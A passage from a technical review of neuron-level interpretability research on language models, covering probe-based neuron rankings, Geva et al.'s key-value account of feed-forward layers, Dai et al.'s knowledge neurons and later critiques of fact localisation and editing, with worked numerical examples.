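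To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier, Antverg and Belinkov combined each ranking with two probes. One was a linear classifier like that of Dalvi et al. The other, from a 2020 study by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, models activations as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and adds the most useful neuron at each step. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT. In about half of them, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate but less selective, so some of its accuracy came from memorising words.

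They added a ranking that needs no probe, called Probeless. For an attribute with two values, a neuron's score is the absolute difference between its average activations for the two. A neuron that averages 0.7 on singular words and 0.1 on plural words scores 0.6. For more than two values, the score is the sum of the differences over all pairs.

To find out which neurons the model uses, they changed the selected neurons and looked at the word the model then produced. The ideal result keeps the word but changes the attribute, as when "makes" becomes "made". Ablation was ineffective, since they could usually set 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons in a layer to zero before the output changed at all. So they instead shifted each neuron toward its average for the attribute's other value, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons selected by Probeless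 kept the word but changed its gender in 37 percent of cases, while setting the same 50 to zero never did.

The table shows this rate at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons changed in parentheses.

| Attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
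| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking, which often led in the probing tests, did worst in all four rows. This is good evidence that what a probe can read differs from what the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov also conclude that Probeless is best at selecting neurons that the model uses, but their test favours it. Each neuron's shift is proportional to the difference between its two averages, which is also what Probeless ranks by. At the top of the list, a neuron with a difference of 0.6 moves by 4.8 and one with a difference of 0.1 by 0.8. Probeless therefore changes the vector more than any other choice of the same number of neurons would, and this larger change may explain part of its lead. A comparison with shifts of equal total size would show whether it does.

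The task was also easy, because Antverg and Belinkov did not hide any words and multilingual BERT only had to reproduce a word it could see. A neuron that matters for this might not matter when the model has to infer a missing verb form from context.

### Agreement between rankings

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, including Durrani and Sajjad, came closest to replying in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023). They accept that probe accuracy is a poor way to judge a ranking of neurons. In their test on BERT, a probe for whether a word had a given part of speech was 81 percent accurate with 30 random neurons and 92 percent accurate with 100.

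As an alternative, Fan et al. count each method's selection of a neuron as a vote, assuming that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods select it. One of their measures divides the number of neurons two lists share by the number that appear on either list. If two lists of ten have five neurons in common, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. They compared six methods, all available in NeuroX, on BERT and two related models.

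On part-of-speech tags in BERT, Probeless had the highest average overlap with the other methods, at 0.27. The 2019 elastic-net method averaged 0.26 and the Gaussian method had the lowest average, 0.09, compared with 0.02 for random lists. Only the most similar pairs, such as Probeless and elastic net, which overlapped by up to 66 percent, fit the abstract's claim that ranking methods share over 60 percent of their top neurons. The averages show that most pairs overlapped far less.

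Fan and colleagues acknowledge that in a vote, similar methods can outvote a better one that is different. Three of the six methods are linear classifiers that differ only in their penalties. Probeless is not one of these three but still came first, so similarity alone does not explain its result. A more serious problem is that Fan et al. did not change any activations. All the methods measure what a vector contains, so their agreement cannot show that the model uses it, and the study does not answer this part of Antverg and Belinkov's criticism.

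Kryvosheieva and colleagues in 2025 and Khan and colleagues in 2026 removed the units they had selected, and in some models accuracy fell only slightly. This suggests that those models did not rely heavily on the selected units. Gradient-based attribution, which Dai and colleagues used in 2022, does not need a separate probe because it scores neurons by their contribution to the model's own prediction.

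## Training text ranked by activation in Geva et al. 2021

Unlike Dalvi and colleagues, who trained classifiers on labelled text, Geva and colleagues worked without labels. They ranked a transformer's training text by how strongly it activated each of 160 neurons, then asked people what the top-ranked text for each neuron had in common. They also examined how each neuron's activation contributes to the model's prediction.

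Geva et al. chose feed-forward layers because most earlier research on transformers had concentrated on attention, although feed-forward layers typically hold two-thirds of the weights. In their model, the feed-forward layers have about 134 million weights, compared with 67 million for attention.

### Keys and values

Leaving out bias terms, Geva et al. write a feed-forward layer as

FF(**x**) = *f*(**x** *K*ᵀ) *V*

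Here **x** is the vector that reaches the layer at one position in the text, with 1,024 entries in their model. *K* and *V* are matrices of learned weights with one row per neuron, and *f* is the rectifier. A single neuron *i* works in three steps:

1. It compares the input with its *key* **k**ᵢ, which is row *i* of *K*. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.
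2. The rectifier turns a negative result into zero. The outcome is the neuron's activation *m*ᵢ.
3. The neuron adds *m*ᵢ**v**ᵢ to the layer's output, where its *value* **v**ᵢ is row *i* of *V*.

In an illustration by Geva and colleagues, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the corresponding value favours "while" as the next word.

The terms come from neural memories, which also compare an input with keys and return a weighted sum of values. But a neural memory computes its weights with a softmax, so that they add up to 1:

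*p*ᵢ = exp(**x** · **k**ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(**x** · **k**ⱼ)

The invented example below shows the difference. The last column gives the softmax weights after a fourth neuron, D, joins the layer.

| Neuron | Dot product | Rectifier | Softmax, A to C | Softmax, A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.786 | 0.251 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.056 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| D | 3 | 3 | – | 0.681 |

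With the rectifier, A's activation stays at 2 whatever the other neurons' activations are, so ranking inputs by A's activation depends only on how well each input matches A's key. With the softmax, an input could drop in A's ranking just because it matched another neuron's key better.

According to Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, the transformer's creators had already compared feed-forward layers to memories. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) turned a feed-forward layer into a form of attention by replacing the rectifier with a softmax and dropping the biases. This changes the computation. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, found that the two versions become equivalent only if the softmax version also has layer normalisation, which rescales a vector's entries. Geva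 and colleagues' contribution was to ask what the keys and values of a trained model contain.

Researchers still use this account. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes attention as a memory for the current context and feed-forward layers as a memory for lasting knowledge. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares feed-forward neurons with features that a second network learns from the activations.

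### An earlier method for LSTMs

Erhan and colleagues had asked in 2009 how to combine a neuron's top inputs into one description. Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019), in *TX-Ray*, the NLP precedent that Geva and colleagues cite, pointed out that this is easier with words than with images, because a program can average over repeated occurrences of the same word. They trained an LSTM with 1,500 units on Wikipedia text and then ran 400,000 tokens through it:

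1. For each token, they recorded which unit was the most active and how active it was.
2. For each unit, they collected the tokens on which it came first and averaged its activation for each distinct token.
3. They divided these averages by their sum, which gave a distribution over the unit's preferred tokens.

Suppose a unit ranks first on "but" ten times, with an average activation of 0.6, and on "no" once, with an activation of 0.2. Its distribution is then 0.75 for "but" and 0.25 for "no". The number of times it ranks first on each word doesn't affect these values. A unit that always ranks second gets an empty distribution, however active it is. The method can therefore miss text that activates a unit strongly.

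Rethmeier and colleagues measured how the distributions changed during training using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. At both the 48th and 49th passes through the training text, 1,335 units had a non-empty distribution, and these distributions barely changed between the two passes. Only 544 units had a non-empty distribution at both the first and 48th passes, and their distributions changed much more.

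Rethmeier et al. then trained the network further to classify film reviews and removed groups of units. Removing the 20 units with the largest summed activations, which accounted for 83 percent of total activation, lowered the test score by 1.4 percent. Removing another 85 units, which had gained a distribution only during the further training and accounted for 3 percent of total activation, lowered it by 3.9 percent. Strong activation was a poor guide to importance, as in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car.

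### The search and the annotation

Geva and colleagues assumed that the neurons' patterns come from the text the model was trained on, so they searched that text, WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. They picked ten random neurons in each of the model's 16 layers and computed their activations for every prefix of every sentence.

Graduate students in NLP then read the top 25 prefixes for each neuron, with one student per neuron. They looked for patterns that occurred in at least three prefixes, described them, and marked the prefixes that contained each pattern. They classified each pattern as *shallow*, such as a repeated word or phrase, or *semantic*, such as a recurring topic.

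| Layer | Pattern | End of one prefix | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | "he came off the substitutes" | Shallow |
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | "to leave their bases" | Both |
| 13 | Ends with a time range | "from 11:00 am to" | Semantic |
| 16 | Television shows | "the original NBC daytime version, archived" | Semantic |

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, 65 to 80 percent of the prefixes contained at least one of these patterns. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16.

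Geva and colleagues did not have the students annotate random prefixes for comparison. They argue that a pattern would be unlikely to occur in three of 25 randomly drawn sentences, but this depends on the pattern. If 10 percent of sentences are about sport, there is a 46 percent chance that at least three of 25 random ones are. The students could choose any topic or wording after seeing the sentences, so they would probably have found some pattern in many random sets. Finding a pattern for every neuron is therefore weak evidence. The coverage of 65 to 80 percent is more convincing, though we don't know what it would have been on random prefixes. The lack of a control matters most in the upper layers, where the patterns are more often broad topics, which can fit unrelated sentences more easily than a repeated last word can.

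The students labeled only ten neurons per layer, so Geva et al. also tested the difference between layers on 1,600 neurons, without annotators. They took the top 50 prefixes for each neuron, removed the first, the last or a random token, and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token had the largest effect, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers. This fits the students' labels, since removing the final word should affect a neuron that detects that word more than one that detects a topic.

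In this model, a neuron's activation at a position depends only on the text up to that position. Removing the last token from "The player is able to press" therefore gives the activation the neuron had at "to", so the test measures how much a neuron's activation differs between neighbouring positions. A smaller difference in the upper layers could mean that neurons there respond to topics, which usually continue from one word to the next, or that they respond to phrases of several words and are already partly active before the last word.

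### The "press" neuron

Geva and colleagues print all 25 prefixes for one neuron, number 895 in layer 5. The student who annotated it found a shallow pattern, "Ends with the word 'press'", and a semantic one, "Press/news related".

| Annotation | Prefixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with "press" only | 18 | "She decides not to press" |
| Both patterns | 3 | "Groening told the press" |
| News only | 1 | "Hard to go back to the game after that news" |
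| Neither | 3 | "Leto switched" |

The first label is well supported, because 21 of the 25 prefixes end in "press". The word is a verb in ten of them, as in "It requires players to press". In the others it is a noun that usually refers to journalists or press conferences, but once to a wrestling move, the "Gorilla press". The neuron therefore seems to respond to the written form more than to one meaning, as one would expect in a lower layer.

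The second label is less reliable. The student applied it to "Groening told the press" but not to prefixes ending in "told gaming press" and "At post-game press", which are just as clearly about news. A second annotator might have counted ten news prefixes instead of four. Only one person read each neuron's list, so Geva and colleagues could not measure how often annotators agree.

The student also missed a possible third pattern. More than half of the prefixes mention video games, sport or some other game, including two of the three that fit neither label. The neuron may respond to games as well as to "press", or "press" may simply be common in Wikipedia articles on games, since players press buttons and teams hold press conferences. A comparison with random prefixes ending in "press" would help decide between these explanations. If 60 percent of those also concerned games, the theme would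 not be evidence that the neuron responds to games.

Two of the three prefixes without a label end in "switched", but a pattern needs at least three prefixes. Two others in the list, "She decides not to press" and "she decides not to press", differ only in capitalization, so the list contains at most 24 independent observations.

### Values as rankings of next words

The key determines what activates a neuron, and the value determines what the neuron adds to the layer's output. To see which next words a value favours, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the model's output embedding matrix *E*, which normally converts the final layer's vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary:

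**p**ᵢ = softmax(**v**ᵢ · *E*)

The model scales each value by the neuron's activation, so the probabilities mean little. The ranking of words is the same for every input that activates the neuron, because multiplying the scores by a positive number does not change their order. The method also treats each value as though it were in the final layer, an assumption Geva et al. call naive because the layers in between may represent words differently.

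Unlike the weights of a probe, the value is part of the model's own computation.

For each neuron, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked word of its value vector was the next word in the neuron's top-activating example. In layers 1 to 10, the two words almost never matched. From layer 11 on, they matched for up to 3.5 percent of a layer's neurons, or about 143 of 4,096.

A random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 words would agree 0.0004 percent of the time, but this baseline is too easy to beat because some words are far more common than others. "The" makes up roughly one in 20 words of English prose, so a value that always ranked "the" first would agree about 5 percent of the time. A better baseline would pair each value with the top example of a different neuron, keeping the same predictions and next words. Agreement above that baseline would show that a neuron's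 key and value are related.

Individual neurons provide stronger evidence of such a connection. Geva et al. took the 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single word and looked at the 50 training examples that most activated each corresponding neuron. One value in layer 15 ranked "part" first, and "part" was the next word in 92 percent of the examples, as in "owing in large part". A value in layer 16 that favoured "line" agreed in 84 percent, including "one ship of the line". Neither word is common enough for such rates to arise by chance. Yet for 54 of the 100 values, the top-ranked word did not follow any of the 50 examples, even though these were the values that favoured one word most strongly.

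### How neurons combine in a prediction

To see how neurons act together, Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 random prefixes from the validation text through the model. A typical prefix activated 10 to 50 percent of the neurons in each layer, or about 400 to 2,000 neurons. They then read each layer's whole output as a ranking of words, as they had done with single values. In every layer, for at least about 68 percent of the prefixes, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every neuron in it.

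This can happen because several neurons may agree on a second choice. In the following invented example, both neurons have an activation of 1:

| | "cat" | "dog" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The word "dog" scores highest in the sum, although it is not the top word for either neuron. Labelling each neuron by its top word would therefore omit the information that determines the prediction here.

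For the remaining prefixes, up to 32 percent, at least one neuron favoured the same word as the layer. This does not show that a single neuron determined the layer's prediction, because with 4,096 neurons in a layer, one may match by coincidence, especially if the word is common. The word was a very common one, such as "the" or "of", in 60 percent of these cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43 percent. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very frequent patterns directly.

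The layer's output is also only one part of the model's prediction. A transformer adds it to a running vector, called the residual, that carries the results of all earlier layers. The residual's top-ranked word usually stayed the same after this addition, even though the feed-forward layer's own top-ranked word was usually different. When the residual's top word did change, it rarely became the feed-forward layer's top word. It usually became a third word, a kind of compromise. Geva and colleagues read 100 such cases in the last layer. The new word was related to the old one in 34 of them, as when "later" became "earlier", and unrelated in 66, as when "people" became "same".

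### The share of activations that annotators read

If 10 to 50 percent of neurons are active at a given position, the average neuron is active at 10 to 50 percent of positions. In a text of over 100 million tokens, that is at least 10 million positions. The students read only the 25 where the neuron was most active, which is at most one in 400,000.

Like the top 16 image regions of Girshick and colleagues, the top 25 prefixes leave out moderate activations. If most of a neuron's total contribution to the model's predictions comes from these weaker activations, the label "press neuron" describes only a small part of what it does. Reading samples from several parts of the ranking would help show what else the neuron does, and would have required little extra computation because Geva and colleagues had already scored every prefix.

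Searching a larger dataset does not solve this problem. In 2022, Neel Nanda published Neuroscope, a website with the top-activating text for the neurons of 25 language models, including four versions of GPT-2. According to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), the site displays the 20 passages of 1,024 tokens that activate each neuron most, with each token coloured by activation. For some models, Nanda searched 9 billion tokens. A neuron active on 10 percent of those tokens is active 900 million times, so the 20 peaks displayed are one in 45 million of its activations. A larger search is more likely to include text that activates the neuron strongly, but its top 20 passages are even less typical of the neuron's activations.

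These passages give more context than Geva and colleagues' single-sentence prefixes, but finding the relevant words in 1,024 tokens is harder. DeepDecipher, a website that combines Neuroscope's data with other tools, addresses this with Neuron to Graph, a method that replaces tokens in the top examples to find which ones the activation depends on. Users can also search for the neurons that respond to a given word. In one small model, Garde and colleagues found eight neurons for "apple", of which five responded to the company and two to the fruit, while one was ambiguous. They warn that all the methods on the site start from top-activating text, which may not represent a neuron's general behaviour.

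At least one tool, OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, also shows weaker activations. According to *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), it displays text from several parts of a neuron's activation range, such as the top 0.1 percent and the bottom 50 percent.

### Input search in gated layers

Many recent language models, including Llama and OLMo, use feed-forward layers in which each neuron compares the input with two vectors instead of one key. The neuron adds

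Swish(**w**_gate · **x**) × (**w**_in · **x**) × **w**_out

to the residual. **w**_out plays the part of the value. The function Swish(*a*) = *a* / (1 + *e*⁻ᵃ) is a smooth version of the rectifier. It is close to *a* for large positive numbers, but for negative numbers it returns a small negative number instead of zero.

The activation is therefore a product of two factors that can each be positive or negative. In the table, the dot product with **w**_gate is 2 or −2 and the dot product with **w**_in is 3 or −3.

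| **w**_gate · **x** | **w**_in · **x** | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 |

In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a high activation always means that the input matches the key well. In a SwiGLU layer, where each neuron has two input vectors, it can mean that the input matches both vectors or is opposed to both. A ranking by activation doesn't separate these cases, though they may involve quite different text. The second case tends to rank low, because Swish never falls below about −0.28, which keeps those activations small.

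Gerstner and Schütze therefore searched separately for each of the four combinations. They ran 20 million tokens through OLMo-7B, a 32-layer model, and recorded the 16 strongest examples of each combination, using each text only once per list. They also counted how often each combination occurred.

The main example is a neuron in the last layer. Its **w**_out points towards the word "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely as the next word and a negative one makes it less likely. **w**_gate and **w**_in both point away from "again". When the model is already likely to predict "again", both dot products are therefore negative, which makes the activation positive and strengthens the prediction.

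The search results fit this account. Both factors were negative at 17 percent of positions, and in the strongest of these examples "again" was usually the next word or a plausible one, such as after "once". At 68 percent of positions, the gate factor was positive and the other negative, so the neuron made "again" less likely. The next word in the strongest of these examples was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious pattern in the other two combinations.

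An ordinary input search would have missed the neuron's connection with "again". Its activation reached 3.48 when both factors were positive but at most 1.58 when both were negative, so the top of a single ranking would have contained only examples with no visible pattern. Reading the lowest-ranked examples too, as one should for an LSTM cell, would have added only the adverbs.

Gerstner and Schütze knew from the weights that the neuron was related to "again" before they read the examples, which makes it easier to see "again" as a plausible next word. They could check their reading by comparing the probability the model gives to "again" in each of the four combinations. They do not report how many of OLMo's neurons have a pattern that a single ranking would miss.

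## Attribution and intervention in Dai et al. 2022

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021, in print 2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues started with a fact and looked for the neurons that express it, whereas Geva and colleagues had started with a neuron and read the text that activated it most. Dai and colleagues adopted the key-value account of feed-forward layers and added the hypothesis that these layers store facts and that a few hidden units, which they call *knowledge neurons*, express any given fact.

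Dai et al. studied BERT-base, a transformer that learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. It has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in all. A fact is a triple such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and a prompt states it with the last part missing, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They examined the neurons' activations at the blank, where the model predicts the answer.

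### From a prompt to a few neurons

Let *a* be a neuron's actual activation on the prompt, and let *P*(*v*) be the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron is set to *v* and the rest of the network runs as usual. The neuron's attribution score is

score = *a* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*a*) dα

*P*′ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes as the neuron's value changes. The method is a version of *integrated gradients*, a general technique for dividing a model's output among its inputs. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by raising the neuron's value from zero to *a* in 20 steps, computing the gradient at each step, and multiplying the sum of the gradients by *a*/20.

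The invented example below uses four steps instead of 20, so the sum of the gradients is multiplied by *a*/4.

| Neuron | Activation | Gradients at the four steps | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.050 |

Neuron B is the most active but has almost no effect on the answer. Neuron A shows why the method adds up gradients as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. At that value, A's gradient is only 0.02 because its effect has nearly levelled off, and that gradient alone would give a score of 0.04.

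The selection then has two stages:

1. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score. In the example the threshold is 0.02, so A and C stay.
2. Repeat this for several paraphrases of the fact and keep the neurons that more than 70 percent of them share. With nine paraphrases, a neuron has to appear for at least seven.

The second stage should remove neurons that respond to the wording of one prompt, but it cannot remove neurons that contribute to the answer on every prompt, whatever the fact. Dai and colleagues took their paraphrases from ParaRel, a dataset with expert-written templates. They used 27,738 facts across 34 relations, with about nine templates per relation.

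Adding up a function's gradient between two points gives the difference between its values there, so the formula's exact score is *P*(*a*) − *P*(0), the probability lost when that one neuron is set to zero. As printed, the method is therefore an indirect form of ablation. It would also be slow, since 20 steps for 36,864 neurons and nine prompts require 6.6 million gradient calculations, yet the reported time is 13.3 seconds per fact. The program presumably scaled many neurons together. If so, the scores divide up the joint effect of those neurons, and a single score need not equal the effect of zeroing one neuron.

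In either version, the score needs no separate probe, so it avoids Antverg and Belinkov's objection to probe-based rankings.

The method selected 4.13 neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. This number doesn't show how many neurons a fact needs, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the 70 percent threshold for each relation, in steps of five percentage points, until the average was between two and five.

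Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, or about 30 percent of a typical set, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Some of the neurons selected for "Dublin" may therefore relate to capitals in general.

### Zeroing and doubling the neurons

Dai and colleagues then changed the selected neurons and measured the probability of the correct answer. For comparison, they selected neurons by activation instead of attribution. They tuned this baseline's thresholds by the same procedure, again aiming for an average of two to five neurons per fact, and got 3.96.

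| Change in the correct answer's probability | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

These are relative changes. If the model gave "Dublin" a probability of 0.50, a 29 percent drop would lower it to about 0.36, and "Dublin" could easily remain the top answer. The experiment does not measure how often the answer changed.

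The drop after zeroing is also partly a result of the selection method, because the score picks neurons whose removal should lower this probability. Doubling the activations is the more independent test, since the score uses only values between zero and the actual activation. Doubling raised the probability by 31 percent, which shows that the neurons' influence extends beyond the range used to select them.

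The second column is not evidence against input search, because the comparison concerns a different ranking. The invented activations below show the difference.

| | "The capital of Ireland is ___" | "The capital of Japan is ___" | "She plays the ___" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron B | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Neuron C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The activation baseline compares neurons on one prompt, reading down a column. B comes first in every column because it is always highly active. Input search compares inputs for one neuron, reading along a row, so it doesn't matter that C is less active than B. C's row correctly singles out the prompt about Ireland.

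The real baseline neurons resembled B. Two facts with unrelated relations shared 1.92 of them on average, almost half of each set. A neuron's raw activation is therefore a poor guide to its importance for an answer, though this result leaves open whether the text that most activates a neuron is a good guide to what the neuron does.

### Web sentences ranked by activation

Later in the paper, Dai and colleagues used input search to check the selected neurons. For each fact, they used Bing to collect up to ten texts that mention both entities, such as Ireland and Dublin, and up to ten that mention only the first. They hid the second entity in the first group and random words in the second, and added randomly sampled prompts as a third group. The table gives the average activation over all facts.

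| Text | Neurons chosen by attribution | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions both entities | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Mentions only the first | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons chosen by attribution clearly distinguish the first group from the others, but the groups also differ in what text is hidden. In the first group, it is always the second entity of a fact, often a place name, while in the second group it can be any word. A neuron that helps to predict city names in general would produce a similar contrast. Hiding a different place name in the control texts would have made the comparison fairer.

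For the fact about Dublin, the method had selected two neurons. Dai and colleagues ranked the texts that mention both entities by the average activation of the two:

| Rank | Content | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | A trip to Dublin, "the capital and largest city of Ireland" | 6.36 |
| Second | Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland | 5.77 |
| Second-lowest | Dublin may be Ireland's most iconic destination | 1.27 |
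| Lowest | Enjoying Dublin in a famous Irish city | −0.30 |

The top two texts state the fact, while the bottom two only mention the same places. Two other examples, about a footballer's birthplace and Kuwait's continent, follow the same pattern. But the top two texts about Dublin also contain nearly the same phrase, so the neurons could be responding to words like "capital" and "largest city" near the blank.

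The search was also much narrower than that of Geva and colleagues, who ranked the whole training text. This one ranks at most ten texts per fact, and in this example all of them mention Ireland and Dublin, so it cannot show whether the neurons respond just as strongly to "Paris is the capital of France". A search through ordinary text would show this, and it is the obvious next step for neurons that are supposed to belong to one fact.

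### Changing and erasing facts

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues altered what its knowledge neurons add to the layer's output. They first dropped neurons that 10 percent or more of the facts with the same relation shared. For each remaining neuron, they replaced the value vector **v** with

**v** − **t** + 8**t**′

where **t** is the word embedding of the old answer and **t**′ that of the new one. After such an edit, a neuron that used to favour "Dublin" pushes the prediction towards, say, "London" whenever it is active.

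Dai and colleagues tested this edit on ten facts per relation. It changed the model's top answer in 48.5 percent of cases and produced the intended answer in 34.4 percent, so in about one case in seven the new answer was neither the original nor the intended one. The same edit to an equal number of random neurons changed 4.7 percent of answers and never produced the intended one. They report little damage to other predictions.

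Random neurons are a weak baseline because the edit has a strong effect only if the neuron is active at the blank, and a randomly chosen neuron may be barely active there. Editing other neurons with equally high activations would show whether success depends on finding the fact's own neurons or only on writing **t**′ into any active neuron near the output.

To erase a relation, Dai et al. took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their value vectors to zero. They measured the result by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. Its reciprocal is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct answers. The last column gives this mean, calculated from the published figures.

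| Relation | Perplexity before and after | Change for other relations | Mean probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 to 2,996 | +1.1% | 0.07% to 0.03% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 to 38.3 | +4.2% | 3.6% to 2.6% |
| Occupation | 2,279 to 5,202 | +4.3% | 0.04% to 0.02% |
| Work location | 58.0 to 140.0 | +10.1% | 1.7% to 0.7% |

The damage is mostly to the intended relation, which supports the claim that these neurons matter more for it than for others. But "erasing" is too strong a word. The mean probability for citizenship fell by only about a quarter. For birthplaces and occupations, it was so low beforehand that BERT can't have given most of the answers a high probability, and the perplexities don't show how many of the rest were lost.

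### Does a successful edit show where a fact is?

Dai and colleagues treat the effects of their interventions as support for their attribution method. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, questioned this kind of inference. They used GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. For each fact, they compared two measurements at each of several layers.

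The first was *causal tracing*. When prompted that the Space Needle is in the city of ___, GPT-J answers "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the subject's embeddings lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original feed-forward outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.5, because half of the lost probability has been recovered. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

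The second measurement was how well an edit at the same layer worked. The edit used ROME, a 2022 method that changes one feed-forward weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer.

The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made in this model, and near zero at most other layers. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, it should have been positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

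ROME leaves little variance to explain, since its average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the failures at that one layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left much more variance for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

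Hase and colleagues tested causal tracing and ROME, not knowledge neurons. Causal tracing identifies layers, while Dai's method identifies single neurons. ROME computes a new weight matrix for each fact, while Dai's edit adds a fixed combination of two word embeddings. A powerful edit may succeed almost anywhere even if a weak one works only in the right place. Hase and colleagues nevertheless name Dai's study among those that validate a location by changing it, and their objection applies to its logic. A successful edit shows that a component can change the answer, but evidence that the fact is stored there would require at least that comparable edits elsewhere fail. Comparison with random neurons is only a weak version of that test.

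### Knowledge or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the attribution method to grammar rather than facts. They tested the agreement between words like "this" or "those" and the noun that follows, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong.

In BERT, the method again identified very few neurons. For each combination of determiner and noun, Niu and colleagues searched for knowledge neurons across 1,000 sentences. One neuron appeared for every combination with "these" or "those", and another for 93 percent of the combinations with "this" and 75 percent with "that". Neither appeared for determiners of the other grammatical number. Both were in the upper layers, where neurons for facts also tend to be.

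Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words that had not been used to find it, such as "both" and "several", and raised the probability of most singular ones. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural, as "scattered rioting" shows, but occurs more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", regularities in how words occur together, rather than knowledge of facts or grammar.

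They add that the effects are too small to support the original claim. Zeroing the neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 100 to 94.8 percent in the most affected of the four sentence sets they show. They also cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which edits with Dai's method produced the intended answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Dai and colleagues could accept the first result, since they had written that the method also works for other types of knowledge, and neurons for grammatical number do not rule out neurons for facts. But the study shows that passing Dai's tests (the neurons are few, stay stable across prompts, and measurably affect the answer) does not distinguish a stored fact from a pattern of words that tend to occur together. The top-ranked texts about Dublin are ambiguous in the same way.

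A better test would be whether a change carries over to different wording. Niu and colleagues tested this with ROME on GPT-2 XL. After one edit, the model gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. These examples are evidence against treating the edited association as a belief about the world. They are weaker evidence about the neurons Dai et al. identified, because ROME uses a different method to choose what to change.

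### Paraphrases in larger models

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption behind Dai's second stage, that paraphrases of a fact share the same neurons. They located neurons separately for each paraphrase, then divided the number of neurons found for more than one paraphrase by the number of distinct neurons found overall. If three paraphrases yield the sets {A, B}, {A, C} and {D}, only A recurs among the four neurons, so the score is 0.25.

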